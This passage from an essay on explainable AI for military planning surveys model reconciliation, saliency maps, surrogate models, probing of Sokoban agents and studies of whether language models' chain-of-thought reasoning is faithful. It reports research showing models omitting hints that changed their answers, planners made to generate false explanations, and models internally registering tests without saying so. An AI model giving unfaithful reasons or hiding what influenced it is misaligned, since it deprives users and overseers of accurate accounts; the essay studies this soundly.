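A more basic difficulty is that the system needs an accurate model of what the user believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that it has one, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Suppose that in the system's model, the commander expects the engineers to need 8 hours, when she actually expects them to need 2. As before, the system correctly tells her about the bridge, but it doesn't tell her how long the engineers will really need. By her estimate, strengthening the bridge and driving north takes 2 + 4 = 6 hours, which is still faster than the 7 hours by the southern road. She orders the engineers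 to the river, and the convoy arrives three hours later than if it had taken that road.

Researchers have tried several ways to explain a plan without knowing the user's model of the task. Software can prepare one explanation that works for a whole set of possible user models, which also suits a staff whose officers believe different things. It can also estimate the user's model from her question, since a commander who asks "Why not north?" probably thinks the northern road is open. Or it can ignore the user's model and learn from experience what information people find satisfying, though the survey warns that such explanations may no longer be true.

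More recent work puts probabilities on the guesses. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, represent what the user may believe as a list of statements $\phi_i$ with weights $w_i$, where a larger weight means greater certainty. Each possible combination of true and false facts, $\omega$, then has the probability

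$$P(\omega) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\Big(\sum_{i \,:\, \omega \text{ satisfies } \phi_i} w_i\Big),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the only statement is "the northern bridge can carry loaded trucks," with a weight of 2, its probability is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or about 88 percent. The system would put only a 12 percent chance on the commander already seeing why south is better.

The software then searches for an explanation that makes the claim more probable in the user's model while conflicting as little as possible with what she probably believes. This is sensible when several explanations would work, because people more easily accept news that fits what they already think. In the convoy example, though, the only correction that helps contradicts her most firmly held belief, so a system that gave too much weight to avoiding conflict could fail to mention the bridge.

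Even when the software knows exactly what the user believes, reconciliation assumes that she can plan as well as it can. Once the commander knows about the bridge, she still has to work out that the northern route now takes longer than the southern one. That is easy in a plan with three actions, but in one with hundreds she could have every fact right and still not see why no better plan exists. Sreedharan and colleagues concede that people aren't perfectly rational, but say that studies have found the explanations useful in many scenarios. A sensible design would combine the methods, giving her both the fact about the bridge and the 10-hour alternative.

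### Fuel, continuous change and problems with no plan

The models described so far consist of facts that are true or false. Military planning also involves quantities that change continuously, such as fuel, distance and the level of a river. Sarwar's doctoral thesis, *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025), extends contrastive explanation and model reconciliation to *hybrid* systems, which combine separate actions with continuous change.

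Sarwar uses the same cycle of changing the model and planning again for contrastive questions. These include why an action doesn't happen earlier or later, why the plan repeats it so often, and whether a shorter plan exists. A web-based tool lets users put these questions to two planners.

Hybrid planning is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. When a planner returns nothing, the user can't tell whether there is no plan or the software failed to find one. Sarwar partly addresses this by having a separate program check every state that the system could reach within a fixed limit. If none satisfies the goal, no plan exists within that limit. This check would have helped with some of the questions that Krarup and colleagues' planner left unanswered.

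An explanation of *why* no plan exists would be more useful to a commander, because it could show her which order or shortage to change. Suppose each truck carries 400 liters of fuel and burns 60 liters an hour, and the only open road takes 7 hours. The trip needs 420 liters, so there is no plan. The tank size, fuel consumption and length of the drive can't all be satisfied together, but any two are compatible. Mathematicians call such a group an irreducible infeasible set. Sarwar uses these sets to find the facts a user is missing when she can't see why a problem has no solution.

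Another of Sarwar's methods breaks an impossible problem into stages. It finds waypoints that every route to the goal must pass, then checks which of them the system can reach. The explanation might be that the convoy can get to the river crossing but no farther. The 2020 survey describes a complementary technique that looks for a change to the initial facts that would make the problem solvable. Here the change would be another 20 liters of fuel per truck, which a logistics officer could arrange.

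### When the written model is wrong

Vasileiou and colleagues note that model reconciliation usually assumes the system's model is correct. If the system's data leaves out a recent repair to the bridge, the software will find a difference between its model and the commander's and prompt the commander to replace a true belief with a false one. Chakraborti and colleagues do allow for a dialogue in which the user gets the system's model changed instead, but this works only if the commander has heard about the repair and is confident enough to insist on it.

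Errors about enemy behavior are harder to correct, because nobody can inspect that behavior the way an engineer inspects a bridge. In the basic form of these methods, each action has one certain outcome and no opponent responds to it. If a commander asked such a planner why her battalion should attack from the south rather than the north, it could compare the two attacks only under the developers' assumptions about the defenders. If the developers assumed the defenders would stay in place, the planner might report a six-hour advantage for the southern attack that would disappear as soon as the enemy moved.

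## Can an explanation made after the fact be faithful?

Explanations based on causal links, replanning or model reconciliation come after the planner has found a plan. They can describe the plan accurately and still be wrong about how the planner chose it.

### Two standards for an accurate explanation

An explanation of why a plan works contains claims about the problem, such as that the northern route would take 10 hours. Anyone with the written model can check these claims, regardless of whether the planner, a second program or a staff officer wrote them.

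An explanation of how the system reached its plan is a claim about the system's computation. It is faithful only if the stated reasons actually determined the plan, and confirming it requires showing that they did.

A symbolic planner can meet the first standard without the second. Suppose the convoy's planner looks for the plan with the fewest actions and ignores how long each plan takes. Driving south takes one action and the northern plan takes two, so it picks south. A separate program then shows the commander that south takes 7 hours and north takes 10. Both figures are correct and together they are a good reason to go south, but the planner didn't use them. If the engineers needed only 1 hour to strengthen the bridge, north would take 5 hours and a planner that compared hours would switch, but this one would still send the trucks south.

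The difference hardly matters to the commander judging tonight's plan, because the southern road really is better. But it matters to a logistics officer who has read a month of these explanations and concluded that the system minimizes travel time. She will predict the wrong route the first time the fastest one needs an extra action. DARPA wanted users to learn from explanations when to rely on a system, which requires the explanations to be faithful.

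A learned policy makes both standards hard to meet. It has no written model, so checking a claim about why its plan works requires first writing a model or running the plan in a simulator. Its weights also contain no readable list of reasons that could be used to check an account of how it chose. An engineer could write out the convoy's three actions and confirm that south is fastest, which would justify the policy's choice without showing that the bridge had affected it.

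### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

The best-known case against explaining opaque systems after the fact is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018). The paper mainly concerns predictions in criminal justice and healthcare. Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate, which is a second model built to reproduce most of what an opaque model does.

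Rudin argues that explanations made after the fact "must be wrong." Let $f$ be the opaque model and $g$ the simpler model meant to explain it. If $g(x) = f(x)$ for every input $x$, then $f$ is unnecessary, because $g$ does the same job and people can read it. So if there is still a reason to keep $f$, $g$ must differ from it on some inputs. If $g$ agrees with $f$ 90 percent of the time, it is wrong about the other 10 percent. If users can't tell which cases those are, Rudin says, they can't trust the explanation, and so they can't trust the system it explains.

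Her other argument is more damaging, because it applies even when the two models agree. A surrogate can give the same outputs as the original while using different information. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica built a simple model that used race to approximate COMPAS's scores, then accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate that uses race could closely imitate a model that uses only those two. She argues only that the surrogate could not show whether COMPAS depends on race, and doesn't claim to know how COMPAS works.

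The same could happen with the convoy. If every weak bridge in the training data was on a northern road, a policy that had learned to avoid northern roads would look the same as one that avoided weak bridges. A surrogate could wrongly describe the policy as avoiding weak bridges and still match every decision in the data. The mistake would be discovered when the policy sent loaded trucks over a weak bridge in the south.

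One reply to Rudin is that an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. The explanation "South, because the northern bridge cannot carry loaded trucks" omits the engineers, the depot's crane and nearly everything else in the planner's model. It could not replace the planner, but it is true if the planner compares hours, and editing the bridge's entry would confirm this. The minimal explanations in model reconciliation are also deliberately incomplete, but every correction in them comes from the system's own model.

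I think the reply succeeds against the claim that all explanations must be wrong. Rudin's argument applies to a model that is supposed to stand in for the system on every input. A statement about one decision, such as "without this fact, the system would have chosen differently," can be exactly true while predicting nothing about other decisions. But the reply shows only that faithful short explanations are possible. Someone still has to show that a particular explanation accurately describes the computation, which is easy with a planner's table of facts and difficult with a network's weights.

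An explanation can also be true but leave out so much that it is useless. Rudin shows two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog. One marks a network's evidence that the picture contains a Siberian husky and the other marks its evidence for a transverse flute, but the maps look nearly identical. Each may correctly mark the part of the picture that affected the output, but neither shows how the network used that part.

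She suggests calling the outputs of such methods "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations. That would be an improvement for a planning staff. The staff can test the claim "this policy usually avoids weak bridges" by counting how often it does. Saying "the policy went south because of the weak bridge" encourages more confidence than the same evidence supports.

### What happened when researchers tested saliency maps

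Researchers used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents for several years before anyone looked closely at the explanations. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a study partly funded by the US Air Force, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behavior that were based on these maps. In all 46, researchers took the bright regions to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also proposed an account of what the agent had learned or was doing. Only 3 claims came with further experimental evidence.

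Atrey and colleagues then tested some typical claims, using versions of Atari games in which they could change the state of the game and not just the pixels. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel through the wall, and the map for one agent was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim there. If so, the bright region should have followed the tunnel when the researchers slid the bricks sideways. Instead, it grew fainter when they moved the bricks to the left and brighter when they moved them to the right. The pattern also did not reappear when they mirrored the whole scene, including the ball and paddle. The brightness seems to have had more to do with that part of the screen than with tunnels.

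Their second game was Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The map showed the agent responding strongly to the score on the screen, as if it used the score to keep track of where it was. The researchers altered the score display in four ways, such as freezing it or showing random numbers. The agent's performance fell by varying amounts, but the maps stayed much the same, so they were a poor guide to which changes would disrupt the agent. Correlations between the change in reward and the change in the map's brightness ran from 0.04 to 0.27, and only one was statistically significant.

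The researchers also tested an impression that enemies near the player were brighter than distant ones, which would suggest that the agent was watching for danger. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent relationship between distance and brightness, and moving the enemies closer or farther away made almost no difference. An officer who saw an enemy battalion highlighted on a planning display would naturally conclude that the policy was steering away from it, and this result suggests that the conclusion could be wrong.

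Each map correctly showed how much the output changed when the software altered part of the picture. People went wrong when they used the maps to infer what the agent knew. The alterations may have made that inference harder, since many methods blur or mask pixels in ways that could never occur in the game, and a network's response to an impossible picture may reveal little about its response to real ones. Oregon State's saliency maps for the tank game avoided some of this problem by changing whole objects. But one of the three methods that Atrey and colleagues tested also worked on whole objects, and in Amidar it did no better than the others.

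The experiments show that a convincing reading of a saliency map can be false, and that a fairly simple test can reveal this. They covered only two games and one type of agent, so they don't show how often the maps mislead. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to generate hypotheses, then testing those by experiment. Some later researchers avoided the maps altogether. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) cite this work as their reason for doing so in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, and they experimented on the network's internals instead.

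### Surrogates and the arithmetic of long plans

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 34 works that train a readable surrogate to imitate a learned policy. Half of them use decision trees, which lead through a series of yes-or-no questions to an action. In a tree for the convoy, the first question might be whether the trucks are loaded, and the next whether the northern bridge can carry them.

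Some of these surrogates can't be performing the same calculation as the original, however well they match its behavior. One method in the survey explains a game-playing agent that takes the screen image as input. The method converts the image to a list of characters and their positions, then trains a decision tree on the list. The tree is readable because it starts from objects that people can name, but the network receives only pixels. Another method merges similar situations into one and averages the probabilities of moving between them. This makes a long policy short enough to fit on a page, but if one bridge in a hundred is weak, the average could easily hide it.

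The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of situations in which it picks the same action as the policy:

$$F = P_{s \sim D}\big(\hat{\pi}(s) = \pi(s)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\hat{\pi}$ is the surrogate and $D$ is the collection of situations in the test. The result depends heavily on $D$. If a weak bridge affects the right choice in 2 of every 100 situations, a surrogate that ignores bridges completely can still score 98 percent.

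Agreement that is high for single steps may also be low for a whole plan. If the surrogate matches each step with probability $F$, independently of the other steps, it matches all $n$ steps of a plan with probability $F^n$. With 95 percent agreement per step, the probability of matching a 20-step plan is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36 percent.

| Agreement on single steps | Matches a 5-step plan | Matches a 20-step plan | Matches a 100-step plan |
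|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Almost never |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |

To match 95 percent of 20-step plans, the surrogate would have to agree on about 99.7 percent of single steps.

Disagreements probably aren't independent, though. If the surrogate fails only in one kind of situation, such as river crossings, its errors will cluster. In the extreme case, they all fall in 5 percent of the plans, and the surrogate matches the other 95 percent perfectly. At the opposite extreme, every 20-step plan contains exactly one disagreement, and the surrogate never matches a whole plan. Both cases have 95 percent agreement on single steps, so a planning staff can learn very little from that figure alone. Some disagreements are also harmless, such as reversing the order in which two trucks refuel when either order works. A more useful test would compare whole plans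 and separate the differences that change the outcome from the ones that don't.

In her 90 percent argument, Rudin overlooks one defense available to a staff. Before showing an explanation, software can run the policy and the surrogate on the same problem and withhold the explanation if they disagree. Users would then know about many of the cases in which the surrogate was wrong. But the check can't show whether models that agree do so for the same reasons, so her COMPAS argument still holds.

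If a surrogate matched the policy on nearly every plan that mattered, an army could use the surrogate to plan. The surrogate would then be an interpretable model, and the explanation would be faithful because the rules it showed would be the ones used to choose the plan. Rudin prefers to build interpretable models from the start, which she says seldom reduces accuracy. Saulières lists 54 works on learning a readable policy directly, although the main goal of some was better performance.

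### Reading a plan from inside a network

A more ambitious approach is to find the plan in the network itself. The clearest results come from agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agents learned to play through reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of the game. They output one move at a time, so someone watching sees only the next move.

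Bush and colleagues suspected that the network was forming a plan internally, and looked for it with *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict something from a network's internal activations. For each square of the board, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off that square, or that it never would. Another predicted the direction of the agent's next step onto the square, or that it would never step there. Each possible answer $k$ has a list of 32 weights, $w_k$. The probe multiplies these by the square's 32 activations, $g$, adds up the results, and outputs the answer with the highest total.

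These probes did far better than similar ones that received only the picture of the board. Together, their predictions for all the squares looked like arrows on a map, usually forming connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five turns before its first move, the arrows became more accurate, as one would expect if the network used the extra time to improve its plan.

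Accurate prediction does not show that the network uses this information, since a probe could be picking up some by-product of the real calculation. So the researchers edited the plan and watched what the agent did. They built puzzles with a short route and a long one, knowing that the agent would normally take the short one. Then they changed the activations for chosen squares to

$$g' = g + w_k,$$

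which writes the answer $k$ into the network. They wrote "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success if the agent went on to solve the puzzle by the long route. For comparison, they made edits of the same size using the weights of untrained, random probes.

| Layer of the network | Agent's own route: trained probe | Agent's own route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
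|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much better evidence than a saliency map provides. The researchers predicted a whole course of behavior from their reading of the network, edited part of what they had read, and usually saw what they predicted. But random edits worked about 30 percent of the time in five of the six comparisons, so some successes may have come from disturbing the network near the short route.

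The puzzles in that experiment were also simple and made for the purpose. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports a similar test on standard hard levels, which an agent can't solve by choosing the move that looks best at each step.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied an agent of the same design without using probes. Its internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square. They inspected all the channels and found that 59 hold parts of the plan. In a channel for pushing boxes right, for example, a high number on a square means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous turn, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent. Because the two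 groups differ in size, the researchers also tested 37 randomly chosen plan channels this way, and the share fell by 41.3 percent.

They could also describe how the network builds its plan. It starts routes at both the boxes and the targets and extends them a few squares at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

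That description provides a real example of the gap between justifying a choice and explaining it faithfully. The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes, so an observer could truthfully justify its choice by saying the route was short. But according to Taufeeque and colleagues, the plan channels contain no measure of a route's length. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner. Knowing this, the researchers got the agent to take the longer of two routes, which someone who believed that it compared lengths could not have predicted.

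Taufeeque and colleagues say that the earlier probes found a predictive rather than a causal representation of the plan, because the probes also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with it. Their figures support a weaker version of this claim, since editing the box plan with a probe changed the agent's next action almost as often as editing it with the channels, in 82.5 percent of attempts against 86.3 percent. The gap was much larger for the plan of the agent's own movements, at 20.7 percent with a probe against 53.2 percent with the channels.

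It is uncertain how much of this would carry over to a military planner. The work covers small networks that can see the whole board in a game with fixed rules and no opponent. Even there, 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained, though the main findings held for four more networks trained separately. The researchers also had a good idea of what to look for, since a Sokoban plan consists almost entirely of directions on squares, and nobody has a comparable list for a division's river crossing. Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan. Researchers have also begun trying this on language models, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder meant to recover an agent's whole plan from its activations in small grid worlds.

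If the approach did carry over, a staff could examine a learned policy's course of action before anyone moves, which they otherwise can't do. Officers could see that the policy was going to turn the convoy south at the second junction, and they could wargame the turn. They couldn't learn the reason for the turn from the arrows alone. They would need the kind of detail that Taufeeque and colleagues found for obstacles, where a negative number at a particular square rules out a route.

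### Explanations that are false by design

These researchers were all trying to be faithful, but DARPA's 2016 solicitation also left room for explanations that didn't aim to be. For model induction, its strategy of treating a system as a black box, DARPA suggested using inference and story generation to "'rationalize' plausible explanations of the system's reasoning." The quotation marks around "rationalize" are DARPA's, so its staff presumably saw that the word was awkward.

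A rationalization can be true. Someone who sees trucks turn away from a weak bridge and guesses the reason may well be right, and a guess is a reasonable start if experiments then test it. But software built to produce plausible stories has no tendency to produce true ones. It was strange for DARPA to invite such stories, because its program was supposed to give users *appropriate* trust, and a plausible story makes a bad plan look as reasonable as a good one. Language models have made these stories much easier to produce than they were in 2016.

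Symbolic planners can mislead people more precisely. In its original form, model reconciliation corrects the user's understanding using only information from the system's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues report in their survey that two papers from 2019 relaxed this requirement and got the method to produce false explanations. They think this raises ethical questions about modeling what users believe.

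An explanation is complete if it makes the plan optimal in the user's corrected model, even if the corrections are false. In the convoy example, the commander believes that the northern road takes 4 hours and the southern road takes 7. Telling her that the bridge cannot carry loaded trucks makes the southern road optimal in her model, but so does telling her, falsely, that the southern road takes only 3 hours. Each explanation consists of one correction, so a program that looked for the shortest complete explanation and ignored the truth would rank them equally. If she believed the false one, she would approve the right road but expect the trucks four hours before they arrived.

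The temptation to invent an explanation grows with the size of the problem. In Chakraborti and colleagues' earlier logistics tests, the smallest true explanation needed four or five corrections, where a single invented correction might have been enough. Designers who judge explanations by how short or satisfying people find them could reward false ones without meaning to deceive anyone. An organization that finds accurate explanations awkward, as the developers of Full Spectrum Command did, might also welcome software that offers more acceptable ones.

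A straightforward safeguard for symbolic planners is an independent program that compares each correction with the planner's written model before the commander sees it. The program would reject the 3-hour figure because the figure in the model is 7 hours. It needs access to that model, which a company selling a proprietary planner might refuse. A rationalized account of a learned policy is much harder to check, because the auditor would have to find out by experiment what the policy had actually used.

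## Do a language model's stated reasons show why it chose a plan?

A language model writes a plan and its justification by the same process, so a fluent justification that cites a weak bridge doesn't establish that the bridge affected the plan. Further training doesn't necessarily fix this. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of thinking, points out that most such training rewards a correct answer and ignores that text.

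Many researchers nevertheless treat a model's chain of thought as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) examined a year of papers that used chains of thought and estimated that about a quarter presented them as a way to make models interpretable. Among the papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did.

The saliency maps and surrogates in the previous section are produced after the decision, so they can't influence it. *Reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write at length before answering, produce their stated reasoning first, and every word they write becomes part of the input for the next one. The text can therefore be part of the calculation, like figures on scrap paper, or it can have no effect because the network's choice of the southern road was already fixed before it wrote anything. Only experiments on the text itself can show which is the case.

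### Planting a reason and looking for it

In the most common experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and collect the cases in which the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so faithful reasoning should mention it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues ran this experiment for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

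Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. He used 498 exam questions, some at graduate level, and the hints always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. The type of hint also made a large difference:

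| What the hint claimed | Share of switches in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

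The first two rows should worry a planning staff most, because deference to authority and consistency with earlier advice are common pressures in a headquarters. If an officer's request mentions that the commander prefers the northern road, a model might propose north because of that remark but explain the choice by distance and road surface. The commander would then take the explanation as independent support for her own idea.

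The percentages are less reliable than their precision implies. Young had another language model judge the reasoning and did not check a sample by hand. A second automatic method put the overall rate at 82.6 percent, and the rate for the professor hint at 97.3 percent instead of 53.9. The results differ partly because the second method counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgment, while in the first the language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly double that of Chen and colleagues. He attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. We can safely conclude that models often leave out something that changed their answer, but not that they do so at any particular rate.

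Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one of OpenAI's open models, the figures were 93 percent and zero. A commander who received only the finished course of action and its rationale would miss most of these disclosures.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that such tests may mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. Any readable account of a network leaves out most of what the network computed. The same argument was used to defend short explanations against Rudin, but it is weaker here because the researchers count only cases in which the hint seems to have changed the answer.

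Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. For example, it might say yes both when asked whether the northern route is faster than the southern one and when asked whether the southern route is faster. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely. Reading more critically may not catch the problem because, according to *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, hidden information can nudge a model's choices while the text stays plausible enough to pass a check for logical errors.

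A military staff could run the hint test on its own planning tool, much as Debrief reran its simulated pilot with facts removed. Officers could submit the same planning request with and without the commander's preference, several times each because a language model's output can vary between runs. If the preference changed the route, they would know it had influenced the plan, whatever reasons the tool gave. But they would find only the influences they thought to test.

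### Correct plans after irrelevant reasoning

Exam questions are a poor test of planning. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), whose work DARPA and the US Office of Naval Research helped fund, tested planning directly in *Beyond Semantics*. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid.

In the training examples, a record of a search came before each correct path. The search used A\*, a standard algorithm that always extends the route through the square $n$ with the lowest value of

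$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n),$$

where $g(n)$ is the distance already traveled to reach $n$ and $h(n)$ is an estimate of the distance left. The record lists the squares that the algorithm considers, with both numbers for each. Since A\* has exact rules, a program can check every line of reasoning that the trained model later writes. Nobody can do that for pages of ordinary English.

The researchers then trained other models on *swapped* records. Each maze still came with its own correct path, but the search record before it belonged to a different maze. This table compares the two kinds of training:

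| Mazes used for training | Mazes used for testing | Correct plans, true records | Correct plans, swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Corridors without loops | Caves carved by a random walk | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves carved by a random walk | 62.1% | 95.4% |

Writing something before the path clearly helped, because a model trained on corridor mazes without records solved only 10 percent of such mazes. But the writing didn't have to be about the maze. The models with swapped records also produced correct plans, and none of those plans came after valid reasoning.

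Even the models trained on true records sometimes reached a correct plan through invalid reasoning. On familiar corridor mazes, 97.7 percent of correct plans followed a valid record. In a separate test on mazes harder than those the model had trained on, the share was 51.8 percent. An officer would therefore have less reason to rely on the text when a problem is harder than those in training, which is when she most needs help with the plan.

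Reinforcement learning could make this worse. When Valmeekam and colleagues used it to train the random-wall model further, the share of its plans that were correct on similar mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of those correct plans with valid reasoning fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent. The decline isn't inevitable, since the corridor model's valid reasoning stayed about the same or improved slightly. But an army that bought the model with the best plans could get less reliable reasoning.

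One illegal step makes a whole record invalid, so an invalid record may still be mostly right. The models were also tiny by current standards, and the researchers had trained the swapped versions to write irrelevant text. Fine-tuning a larger, ready-made model gave broadly similar results, but the experiments don't show that a leading model's reasoning in English is meaningless. Valmeekam and colleagues claim only that such text can help a model without meaning what a reader takes it to mean.

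Even a valid record would not have proved that the reasoning was faithful, because a network could write out a flawless A\* search but find the path in some other way.

### When the model has to write to work something out

If a language model can't do a calculation without writing, the text it writes has to contain at least some of the calculation. Similarly, most people can add 3 and 4 in their heads but need paper for long division. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025).

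METR changed the usual hint test in two ways. It replaced multiple-choice questions with math problems that the models couldn't solve on their own, so a correct answer meant the model had almost certainly used the clue. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, including one that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. METR classed a clue as requiring written reasoning if a model that had to answer immediately gave the clue's solution a probability of 1 percent or less.

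In 21,272 runs with clues of that kind, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. This is the strongest evidence that stated reasoning can show how a model reached an answer.

But METR's standard was more lenient than Young's. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it contained every major step, even if it gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. When METR required the reasoning to mention the clue, models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. A commander needs to see the steps so she can check the arithmetic in a calculation of the bridge's load, but she also needs to know whether the load limit came from an engineer's report or a rumor.

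METR also gave the reasoning to a second language model that had not seen the clue and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model correctly identified 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and 96.2 percent of those that hadn't. So a careful reader can sometimes infer a reason that the text leaves out. But METR had to write a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use clues consistently, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often than they otherwise would.

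The pattern seems to hold for newer models. In the forum post *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, Dhoot and Hao (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They measured how often each model followed a hint without disclosing it, then subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points for simple hints, with GPT-5.5 the highest, and was at most 5 points for hints that required calculation. They used only 60 questions and acknowledge that the models may have ignored the hints that required calculation because they couldn't decode them.

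Suppose an empty truck in the convoy weighs 9 tonnes, it carries six pallets of 1.2 tonnes each, and the northern bridge can take 15 tonnes. The loaded truck weighs $9 + 6 \times 1.2 = 16.2$ tonnes, so it can't cross. A model that needs to write out this sum will probably leave figures that an officer can check. The commander's preference for one road requires no calculation, so it could change the model's choice without appearing in its stated reasoning. Stated reasoning is therefore better evidence of the calculations behind a plan than of bias or deference.

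Whether a task requires written reasoning also depends on the model. Dhoot and Hao found that most of their models needed written reasoning to multiply numbers with several digits, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. A calculation that one model has to write out may therefore not appear in its successor's written reasoning.

### Comparing the text with the network

Researchers can also look inside the network while it writes. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large reasoning models. At successive points in the reasoning, they trained a probe to predict the final answer from the network's activations. They also cut the reasoning short at each point and made the model answer immediately. Finally, they gave the text so far to another language model and asked whether the reasoning had settled on an answer.

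On easier questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers often matched the final answer almost from the start. The model that read only the text couldn't identify the answer until much later. Boppana and colleagues call this "performative" reasoning, because the text still reads like deliberation after the answer is largely settled. Stopping when the probe was confident cut the text on these questions by up to 80 percent with similar accuracy.

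On harder science questions, by contrast, all three methods started near chance and improved together as the model wrote, so the text seems to have contributed to the answer. Boppana and colleagues compared how quickly the internal measures and the text reader gained accuracy, with a gap of zero meaning that they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the average gap between the probe and the reader was 0.417 on the easier questions and 0.012 on the harder ones. For the other model, GPT-OSS 120B, it shrank only from 0.435 to 0.227, so the two don't always agree closely on harder questions.

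Planning a river crossing is probably more like the hard questions, and a routine choice between two familiar roads is probably more like the easy ones. But the experiment shows when the answer became predictable, not what determined it. Even on a hard problem, the text could reach the answer at the same time as the network and still leave out one of the reasons for it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the reasons themselves in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method estimates which words an internal state makes the model likely to write, either immediately or later. For each layer $\ell$ of the network, they calculate

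$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the network's state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ in the text, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is its state at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The formula gives the average effect of a small change in $h_{\ell,t}$ on $h_{\text{final},t'}$ over a thousand sample texts. Researchers can use it to turn an internal state into a short list of words.

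The results give some support for trusting a model's stated reasons, because the concepts it can put into words also play a part in its harder reasoning. The model uses the same small set of internal representations to report concepts and to reason with them. When the researchers suppressed that set, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning.

But most of the network's processing lies outside this set, where the model can't report it. Even concepts inside the set may not appear in its output. In some safety tests, the internal readings included words such as "fake" and "fictional," indicating that the network had registered the scenario as a test, even when its output didn't make this explicit. A similar reading could show that a planning tool was responding to the commander's preference. The method is approximate, however, and in its basic form it finds only concepts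 that correspond to a single word or piece of a word, so it could find "bridge" but not "cannot carry loaded trucks."

### Newer models may reveal less

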